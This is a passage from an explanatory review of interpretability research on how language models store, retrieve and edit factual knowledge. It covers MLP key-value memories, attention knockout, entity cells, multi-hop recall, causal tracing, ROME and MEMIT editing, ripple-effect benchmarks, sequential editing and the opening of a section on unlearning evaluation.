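The model still needs information about the company. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, work as a memory. All four authors list Tel Aviv University, two also list Ai2, and one also lists Cornell Tech.

Their argument starts from the sum over neurons given earlier. With the neurons' input vectors as the rows of a matrix K and their output vectors as the rows of a matrix V, that sum becomes

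MLP(x) = σ(x Kᵀ) V

A "neural memory", a kind of network that other researchers had designed for storing and looking up items, computes

memory(x) = softmax(x Kᵀ) V

The only difference is that softmax makes the weights sum to one. Each input vector can therefore count as a key that matches some pattern in the text, and each output vector as the value stored under that key.

This resemblance would hold even for a network with random parameters, so the proposal depends on what the keys and values contain. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten keys from each layer and found the 25 training passages that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students in NLP then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

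The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 keys, and 3.6 per key on average. The patterns covered 65–80% of the passages. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched surface patterns such as a shared last word, while those in layers 10 to 16 more often matched topics. The standard was lenient, since a pattern counted if it appeared in only three of a key's 25 passages, and only one student judged each key.

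The values gave weaker results. The researchers projected each value onto the vocabulary and checked whether its top token was the next word in the passage that activated the key most. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, thousands of times higher than chance. A single neuron seldom determines a layer's output. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical passage, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of them.

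*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from Ai2 and Bar-Ilan, added random vectors as a control. Annotators looked for a common theme among the 30 tokens that each value promoted most. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2, annotators could assign 37% of the tokens to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55% and 23%.

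The paper also works out how such a neuron changes a prediction. Suppose a neuron with output vector v is active with strength m, so that it adds m·v to the hidden state. If e_w is the output matrix's row for token w, then before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the probability of w is multiplied by

exp(m · (e_w · v))

The strength m depends on the text, but e_w · v does not, so an active neuron always favours the same tokens. When a token rose to the top of the ranking, a few neurons had usually pushed it up strongly. When a token lost the top place, the neurons' average effect on it was close to zero, which suggests that other tokens had overtaken it.

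Researchers still use this description of MLP layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares it with a newer method. But the two early studies found patterns and themes rather than individual facts. For example, a neuron that responds to television shows doesn't record which network broadcast them.

### How does the model pick out the owner?

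The 2023 study by Geva and colleagues examined retrieval, specifically when the last token of a factual query receives the information needed to answer it. They used roughly 1,200 queries for each of GPT-2 and GPT-J, all of which the model answered correctly.

Their main tool was attention knockout, described earlier, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens. In "Beats Music is owned by", it can stop "by" from attending to the subject, "Beats Music". The researchers applied it to every head in a window of nine neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, moved the window up through the model, and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell. They blocked several layers at once because information that can't pass at one layer may pass at the next.

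Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, such as "is owned", reduced it by 35–45%, at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject. This order was the same whichever came first in the sentence.

Geva and colleagues explain the pattern in three steps. In the first, the early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at the subject's last token, here "Music". The researchers measured this by projecting that hidden state onto the vocabulary and counting how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far above the share at other positions. In GPT-2, deleting the outputs of early MLP layers reduced the share by about 88%, while deleting attention outputs reduced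 it by less than 30%. The measure counts any related word, so it reflects general association more than correct facts.

In the second step, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last position. In the third, the last position uses the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state. The researchers counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the last position was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, at least one attention layer met this test for 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the rate for attention layers to 30.2%.

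Attention did more than copy the subject's strongest association. At the point of extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens promoted by the subject's hidden state. In the hidden state at "Music", for example, "Apple" might rank behind hundreds of other tokens.

Some of the knowledge needed to choose it may be in the attention heads themselves. Multiplying a head's fixed matrix, W_VO, by the embedding matrix on both sides gives a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

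G = E W_VO Eᵀ

Each entry in the table shows how strongly the head promotes one token when given another as input. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the answer was among the ten tokens that at least one head promoted most strongly for part of the subject's name. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48. The table is only an approximation because it describes how the head acts on raw embeddings, while in the running model the head receives hidden states that already contain information added by earlier layers.

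The three steps describe the most common route in two older models well, but they don't cover every answer. For almost a third of GPT-2's correct answers, no attention layer had the answer as its top token, and the study left out wrong answers.

### Is there a neuron for Barack Obama?

Enrichment could happen gradually across many neurons, or it could begin with a few that recognise the subject. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that recognise a subject, which they call entity cells. The name alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Geva is the only author at a university, and the others are independent or at Mentaleap.

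They chose 200 well-known people, places and other subjects and gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron, then subtracted the neuron's average over 399 unrelated prompts and divided by its standard deviation. This gave a standardised activation z, from which they calculated a stability score:

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

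The denominator also includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Ignoring that constant, a neuron with activations of 9 and 11 scores 10² / 1 = 100, while one with activations of 2 and 18 has the same mean but scores only 10² / 8 = 12.5. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell for that subject.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, 99% of the candidate cells were in the first six layers. The researchers then suppressed each cell by multiplying its activation by a negative number. Multiplying the Barack Obama cell's activation by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In this kind of test, 131 of the 200 cells selectively affected recall about their own subject without disrupting the model.

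For the opposite test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the hidden state at X to an average over many subjects and then activated one subject's cell. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name included, activating the cell for the replaced name succeeded 63.3% of the time. Activating another subject's cell succeeded 1.8% of the time, as did using the average hidden state alone.

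The damage caused by a negative multiplier doesn't prove that the model needs the neuron, because the multiplier removes the neuron's contribution and also pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction. In the second test, the researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each subject, which probably raised the success rate. They also used only two prompts per subject, and among more than half a million neurons, some will score highly just because their two activations are nearly equal by chance.

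Chance can't explain most of the results, though. The same neuron usually ranked first when the researchers misspelled Obama's name, wrote "FBI" in full or wrote "Paris" in other scripts. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 subjects. But Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, so at least some of these neurons respond to a cluster of related things.

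The results were weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of those, subjects that passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The injection test here compares probabilities, so its counts don't match the 63.3% above. Among the cells that passed the suppression test, OLMo's success rate was as high as Qwen's, but suppressing an OLMo cell also harmed recall about the control subject. The candidates in these four families also tended to be deeper in the model. Entity cells may be part of how Qwen2.5 recalls facts, but not of how language models do so in general.

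Even in Qwen2.5, a cell seems to identify the subject rather than store each fact about it. Activating the Obama cell lets the model answer questions about his wife, but the name "Michelle" must still come from somewhere else.

### Facts that depend on other facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model has to get from *Imagine* to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono, without writing down the intermediate step. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how six Llama and Pythia models with 32 to 80 layers do this. Four of the paper's five authors are at Tel Aviv University.

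They started with 82,020 such queries and removed those a model could answer without all the information. For example, they discarded a query if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of *Imagine* is". They then used Patchscopes to investigate what each hidden state represented, by inserting it into a prompt that made the model describe it.

The intermediate answer, here Lennon, could be read at the last token of "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, usually starting in an early layer. The final answer appeared later, at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9, for queries answered correctly. The model seems to retrieve the two facts in order, so the second retrieval has to rely on knowledge in the later layers.

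This may explain why models sometimes fail even though they store both facts. If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the link to Ono. The researchers tested this by "back-patching", which means taking a hidden state from a later layer, putting it into an earlier layer at the same position and letting the model continue from there. For 32–66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the position, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

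That is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve, because the researchers picked the pair of layers afterwards, from almost 500 possible pairs in a 32-layer model. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate answer became readable three layers later in failed queries than in successful ones, but in two of the six models it became readable slightly earlier in failed queries. Late identification therefore probably causes some failures, but not all.

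In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) at Google, University College London and Tel Aviv University asked how often models can do this. They worried that a model may have seen the first and last items together in training. For example, if asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could say "United States" because that country often appears near her name.

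They therefore built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 queries in which the two items never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. These stand in for the training data of models whose makers don't publish it. For each model, they counted only queries for which it knew both separate facts:

latent composability = (two-step queries answered correctly) / (two-step queries for which the model knows both facts)

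They also excluded answers that the model could guess from the wording, and cases where it wrote out the intermediate step.

The results depended heavily on the type of intermediate answer. When it was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is", GPT-4o scored 84.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, they scored 5.7% and 6.7%. Their overall scores of about 8% mostly reflect the year queries, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it scored 92.8%.

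These were leading models in 2024, and current ones may do better. Within each model family, larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear more often in training data, or are combined there more often. In Mistral 7B, Patchscopes also detected the intermediate answer more often when it was a country. This fits the account by Biran and colleagues, since the second step can't begin until the model has completed the first.

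### Which layers hold the fact?

The studies disagree about which parts of the model are involved. The 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues emphasises early MLP layers and the parameters of later attention heads. It contrasts this with results from causal tracing (explained in the next section), which pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. Yona and colleagues found their cells in the first six layers of Qwen2.5, but deeper in other model families.

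The evidence also conflicts on which layers produce the answer in the last step. In GPT-2, attention layers produced the answer as their top token about twice as often as MLP layers did. Biran and colleagues applied nearly the same test to two-step queries and found that, when the answer was correct, MLP layers produced it more often than attention layers in all six of their models. In Llama 2 13B, for example, MLP layers produced the answer in 68.5% of cases and attention layers in 28.8%. The difference could come from the models or from the harder queries. Testing single facts in the newer models would help separate these explanations.

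Part of the disagreement is about what it means to "hold" a fact. Knockout shows at which layers information moves to the last position, causal tracing shows which hidden states can restore an answer after researchers corrupt the input, and projection shows where the answer becomes readable. These layers can differ even if every measurement is right. The evidence for early MLP layers is strongest for general information about the subject. A particular link, such as the one from Beats Music to Apple, is more likely to come from several parts of the model than to be stored in one layer.

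### Facts given in the prompt

Sometimes the model doesn't need its stored knowledge, because the prompt contains the answer. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", it only has to find Ann. Earlier studies had concluded that models do this by position. Pie is in the second pair, so the model answers with the name in the second pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) shows that this method works well only for short lists. Gur-Arieh and Geva are at Tel Aviv University, and Geiger is at the company Goodfire.

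They identified two other methods. In the lexical one, the model looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. In the reflexive one, it holds a pointer to the answer itself. The second is less intuitive, but the lexical method can fail because attention only passes information from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" can't receive information about "tea", so a model asked who loves tea can't find "Tim" by looking for a position that also contains "tea".

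To tell the three apart, the researchers ran a model on two prompts and copied the hidden state at the last token from one run into the other:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| The question is about | Tim | Ann |

Without any intervention, the answer to the first prompt is "tea". After the researchers copy in the hidden state from the second prompt, the answer depends on what that state contains. The model should output "jam" if the state contains "the second pair", "ale" if it contains "Ann", and "pie" if it points to "pie". An output of "pie" could also mean that the hidden state already contained the finished answer, so the researchers ran a separate experiment to rule that out.

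With 20 groups in the prompt, position almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups, but it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the right position, which suggests that the model represents position less precisely there. The lexical and reflexive methods partly made up for this. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a formula combining all three methods agreed 95% with the models' next-token probabilities.

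*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Prakash and others, describes the broader procedure. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise it, the model collects information about a whole group at the group's last token. When a question later mentions one member, the model uses attention to look back to that token and retrieve another member. Prakash and others tested this only with two or three groups and with questions about the last item in a group, where position alone is a reliable guide.

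## Can a stored fact be edited?

If a model stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle in particular weights, changing those weights should make it name another city. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote a single matrix there using a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Belinkov, at the Technion, is one of the four authors, and the others were at MIT and Northeastern University.

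### Tracing a fact

To find where the model stores a fact, they ran it three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". They called this method causal tracing.

1. In the clean run, they recorded every hidden state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so that the model could no longer tell which building the prompt was about.
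3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there.

The last two runs give the indirect effect of that hidden state:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example for GPT-J in which the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. A hidden state that brings back much of the lost probability must carry information the model needs for its answer.

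Meng and colleagues averaged their results across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

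Meng and colleagues then restored a hidden state but kept the MLP outputs of later layers at that token in their corrupted form. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not cause this change. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's last token. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

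### Writing Paris into one layer

ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors. It treats the whole pattern of neuron activations as the key, k, and the layer's output, Wk, as the value, whereas the key-value view described earlier treats each neuron as a separate memory. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model, ROME needs a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model output "Paris".

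For the key, k\*, the researchers put random snippets of text in front of "Space Needle", recorded the neuron activations at the name's last token and averaged them. They found the value, v\*, by gradient descent. They adjusted the layer's output at that token, leaving the weights alone, until the model gave "Paris" a high probability. A second term in the objective kept the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle would remain a tower. The new matrix is then

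W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises which keys commonly occur, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column times one row, which makes it "rank one". Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*, and W_new disturbs the other stored pairs less than any other matrix that does this.

A small example shows how the edit affects other subjects. Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and C is the identity matrix. The key for the Space Needle is (2, 0), the old output is (1, 0) for Seattle, and the desired output is (0, 1) for Paris. Then Λ is (−1, 1) divided by 4, or (−0.25, 0.25). A subject with the key (0, 2) is unaffected, because its key is perpendicular to the Space Needle's. But for a subject with the key (1, 1), the output changes by (−0.5, 0.5), half of the full move to Paris. In a real model, C⁻¹ turns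 the update away from directions that many other keys share, which reduces this spillover.

The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements, making one edit at a time. An edit counted as effective if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. Generalisation is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other things in Seattle, for which the model still gave the true answer the higher probability.

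| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new fact but also spread it to most of the neighbouring subjects, which ROME largely avoided. The measure is lenient, since the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. After ROME edits to GPT-2, the new answer's probability was on average 98 percentage points higher than the old one's on the original prompt and 63 points higher on rephrasings.

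Some of the changes also went well beyond the wording of the edit. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had before the edit. The vaccine claim illustrates a problem that Meng and colleagues acknowledge, which is that an edited model makes up plausible details to go with the new fact. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

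### Thousands of facts at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, with Belinkov again among the authors, extended the approach to large batches. Their method, MEMIT, replaces the requirement that each new pair fit exactly with a compromise that minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the gaps between the desired and the current outputs, the change to the matrix is

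Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ has the same role as C in ROME, but is multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old memories. MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J). Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current and the desired hidden state, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest.

After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, it scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. ROME, which had to make its edits one after another, began to degrade at 32 edits. By 10,000 it scored about 50% on all three measures, no better than chance. But with only a few edits, ROME generalised slightly better than MEMIT. The researchers think this is because of ROME's exact constraint. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*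 (2024) also identifies that constraint as the main difference between the two methods.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing shows where a model stores facts, since editing the layers that tracing identified worked. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues, at Google Research and the University of North Carolina, checked whether the link between tracing and editing held for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places in that layer.

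They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at several layers with the success of an edit at the same layer. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

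There was little variation for tracing to explain in that comparison, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, as well as four other tasks, such as suppressing a true fact or reinforcing it. Across these conditions the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, which closely resembles tracing.

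Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the hidden state. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the ROME paper's conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but it extends to layers well outside the middle. They object to treating a successful edit as proof that the fact was stored in the edited place. They don't reject causal tracing itself, which helped show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better at that token than at others. Their tests cover short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

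### What ordinary training writes

Fine-tuning can also change a fact, and it doesn't require knowing where the fact is stored. *Backward Lens* (2024), by Katz and Belinkov at the Technion and Geva and Wolf at Tel Aviv University, examines what fine-tuning writes into the MLP layers. It studies the gradient, the matrix that training subtracts from the weights in small steps to make a target answer more likely.

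For a prompt of n tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of n simple products:

gradient = x_1ᵀδ_1 + x_2ᵀδ_2 + … + x_nᵀδ_n

Here x_i is the vector that entered the matrix at token i, and δ_i is an error signal that travels back from the output. Each product has rank one, so the gradient has rank at most n. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the rank equalled the prompt's length more than 98.5% of the time in every layer but the last. A researcher can therefore study a few vectors per layer instead of thousands of neurons.

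The error signal starts as a weighted sum of token embeddings. The target token's weight is its probability minus one, and every other token's weight is its probability. Suppose the target is "Paris", and the model gives it a probability of 0.01 and "Chicago" 0.6. Training subtracts the gradient, so it adds 0.99 times the embedding of "Paris" and takes away 0.6 times the embedding of "Chicago". The running sum of hidden states carries this signal back to every layer. Katz and colleagues projected the signals for "Obama grew up in", with "Paris" as the target, onto the vocabulary. Most layers showed "Paris" or related words such as "Macron".

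In the first matrix of an MLP layer, the update adds or subtracts copies of the current inputs to or from the neurons' input vectors, so that the neurons respond differently to similar text. In the second matrix, it moves the output vectors towards the target's embedding. Katz and colleagues call this "imprint and shift". In GPT-2, the largest updates to the second matrix came at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. Fine-tuning therefore changes a fact partly in places that ROME does not edit, which fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that an edit can work in many layers.

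Katz and colleagues also turned the finding into an editing method. They ran the prompt once, took the input to one MLP layer's second matrix at the last token, and added the product of that input and the target's embedding to the matrix. On the edited prompt, this did about as well as ROME and MEMIT. It did worse than ROME on rephrasings and on unrelated facts, perhaps because the input it uses comes from the end of one prompt rather than from the subject. They present the method as a case study and warn that tests of this kind can fail to distinguish editing a fact from merely shifting the output.

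### Editing an image model

*ReFACT* (2023), by Arad, Orgad and Belinkov at the Technion, adapts ROME to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. A text encoder called CLIP first turns the description into vectors, and ReFACT edits one matrix in that encoder, about 0.24% of the model's parameters. The edit can, for example, make the description "The President of the United States" produce pictures of Joe Biden instead of Donald Trump.

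ROME's method for choosing the value did not work well here because the encoder doesn't predict a next word. The researchers instead looked for a value that brought the encoding of "The President of the United States" close to that of "Joe Biden" and kept it far from those of "Donald Trump" and unrelated phrases such as "A cat".

The researchers tested ReFACT on 100 edits of people's roles and objects' appearance. It changed 93% of images for the edited prompt and 87% for related prompts, and left 95% of images for unrelated prompts unaffected. TIME, an earlier method, scored 52%, 43% and 75%, but the researchers had to adapt it because it was designed for old and new prompts that share words. On TIME's own benchmark, ReFACT's lead in specificity was only three points. Ninety edits in a row worked almost as well as single edits. The main weakness was that editing one facial feature could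 turn the person into somebody else.

### Do the consequences follow?

Efficacy, generalisation and specificity don't test whether a model draws the consequences of a new fact. If Lionel Messi moves to a club in another country, his country of residence should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested this with a benchmark called RippleEdits. All five authors are at Tel Aviv University, and Globerson and Geva were also at Google Research. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and six kinds of question follow:

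| Test | What the edited model should know |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling is now Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
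| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

The paper's abstract lists 5,000 edits, but the groups described in the paper add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose underlying facts the model already knew, so a low score can't be due to a failed edit or missing knowledge.

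ROME, MEMIT and the older method MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model. They scored at least 86.8% on aliases in every setting, but the other tests were harder. On GPT-2, ROME scored about 38% on relation specificity and on each kind of composition, and 26.5% on logical generalisation. The logical questions were much harder for popular subjects. On GPT-J, ROME scored 5.5% on these, compared with 53.8% for random subjects.

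ROME's design probably explains part of this. Its key is the pattern of activations at the end of the subject's name, and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records does not contain Prince's name. The edited value also only has to make the model produce the new answer, and the procedure does not address the new sibling's profession.

A much simpler method did best. The researchers left the weights unchanged and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its failures were also less harmful. When LLaMA failed after a ROME edit, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer 34.5% of the time and declined to answer (e.g. "unknown") 45% of the time. With the new fact in the prompt, these figures were 18% and 71%. But the change lasts only as long as the new fact stays in the prompt.

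These models date from 2019 to 2023, and newer ones may handle implied facts better. Researchers kept using the benchmark, and *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) calls it the most widely used one for ripple effects.

### Facts that resist the prompt

Edits made in the prompt can fail too. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) examines which facts are hard to change this way. Six of its seven authors are at Tel Aviv University. The researchers labelled which person, place or thing each phrase in Wikipedia refers to, including indirect phrases such as "the team", and then trained 12 small models on the text. This let them count, for example, how often France and Paris appeared together in a model's training data, and at which training steps.

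They gave saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is", and counted an edit as successful if the model answered "Rome". Edits worked best when the subject and its true answer had rarely occurred together in training. Edits also worked better when the subject had rarely occurred with the false answer, so frequent mentions of France alongside Rome made the model less likely to answer "Rome". One possible reason is that the model has already learned some other relation between France and Rome.

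Editing success was between 58% and 78% at the first saved version, after 10,000 training steps. After about one pass through the data, the model's strong associations became hard to edit. For weaker associations, success fell, partly recovered and then fell again. Facts on which the model had switched between right and wrong answers during training were easier to edit at the end of training.

These results are correlations in small models without instruction tuning, and the prompts simply assert a falsehood. An "Imagine that" prompt might well override a stored fact more easily in a larger model. The pattern still matters for updating a model, because a correction in the prompt is least likely to override the facts that appear most often in the training data.

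### Do edits survive more edits?

MEMIT stored its 10,000 facts in one batch, but in practice facts change one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit up to 2,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J one after another. Specificity declined steadily, as it did with ROME. The model forgot just over a third as many earlier edits with MEMIT as with ROME, and single edits were less likely to destabilise the whole model.

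Two papers from 2026 offer explanations and partial remedies. According to *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, repeated edits gradually distort the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly. The model's general abilities depend on these directions, so the paper's remedy, REVIVE, removes the part of each update that interferes with them. *More Edits, More Stable* attributes stable editing to a component called lifelong normalisation, without which performance collapsed immediately. When it was used, successive updates to Llama 3 8B stayed limited in size and became nearly perpendicular to one another, so early edits made later ones more stable.

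Other methods break down far sooner. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method called RoSE outperformed its rivals for the first 20 consecutive edits to Llama 3.1 8B, with an overall score of 67.3%, but its score fell to 59.2% after 40. On Qwen2.5 7B it still led after 40 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (November 2026), which compares methods over 10,000 successive edits, still names forgotten edits and the collapse of general abilities as the two main challenges. So thousands of successive edits are possible with the right safeguards, which plain ROME and MEMIT lack.

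There is less evidence of practical use. Meng and colleagues described ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge, and did not intend it for large-scale updates. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geva and two Technion researchers, lists ROME and ReFACT among the field's best examples of findings that led to concrete, tested actions, but it calls such targeted repairs "not yet fully practical". These methods also need access to a model's weights, so only the developer can use them on a closed model. Everyone else has to put the new fact in the prompt.

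## Can knowledge be erased from a model for good?

A company may want to remove a person's email address, a copyrighted story or dangerous technical knowledge from a model it has already trained. Retraining the model without the unwanted text is expensive, so researchers try to erase the knowledge afterwards, which they also call unlearning. They usually check the result by asking the model questions, but a model that no longer gives the answers may still contain the knowledge. This matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

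Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined the weights directly in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* and found that common unlearning methods suppress knowledge while the model runs but barely change the weights that hold it. Of the five authors, only Geva is at one of the three universities. The final version appeared at EMNLP 2025 as *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

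### Finding the weights that hold a concept

Hong and colleagues' benchmark, ConceptVectors, builds on the earlier finding that a neuron's output vector often promotes tokens with a common theme. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, for example, one neuron in layer 20 promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog", "Row", "Vol" and "wand". They call an output vector a concept vector if its top tokens clearly point to one specific concept.

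The model has 352,256 neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so they narrowed the search in three steps:

1. In each layer, they ranked the output vectors by their average score across the vocabulary and discarded 30% of them.
2. GPT-4 rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed a single concept. The researchers then reviewed the highest-rated vectors themselves.
3. They added random noise to each chosen vector and asked the model ten questions about its concept. They kept the vector only if these answers changed substantially while answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

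This left 105 concept vectors in Llama and 180 in OLMo 7B, all in the middle and upper layers.

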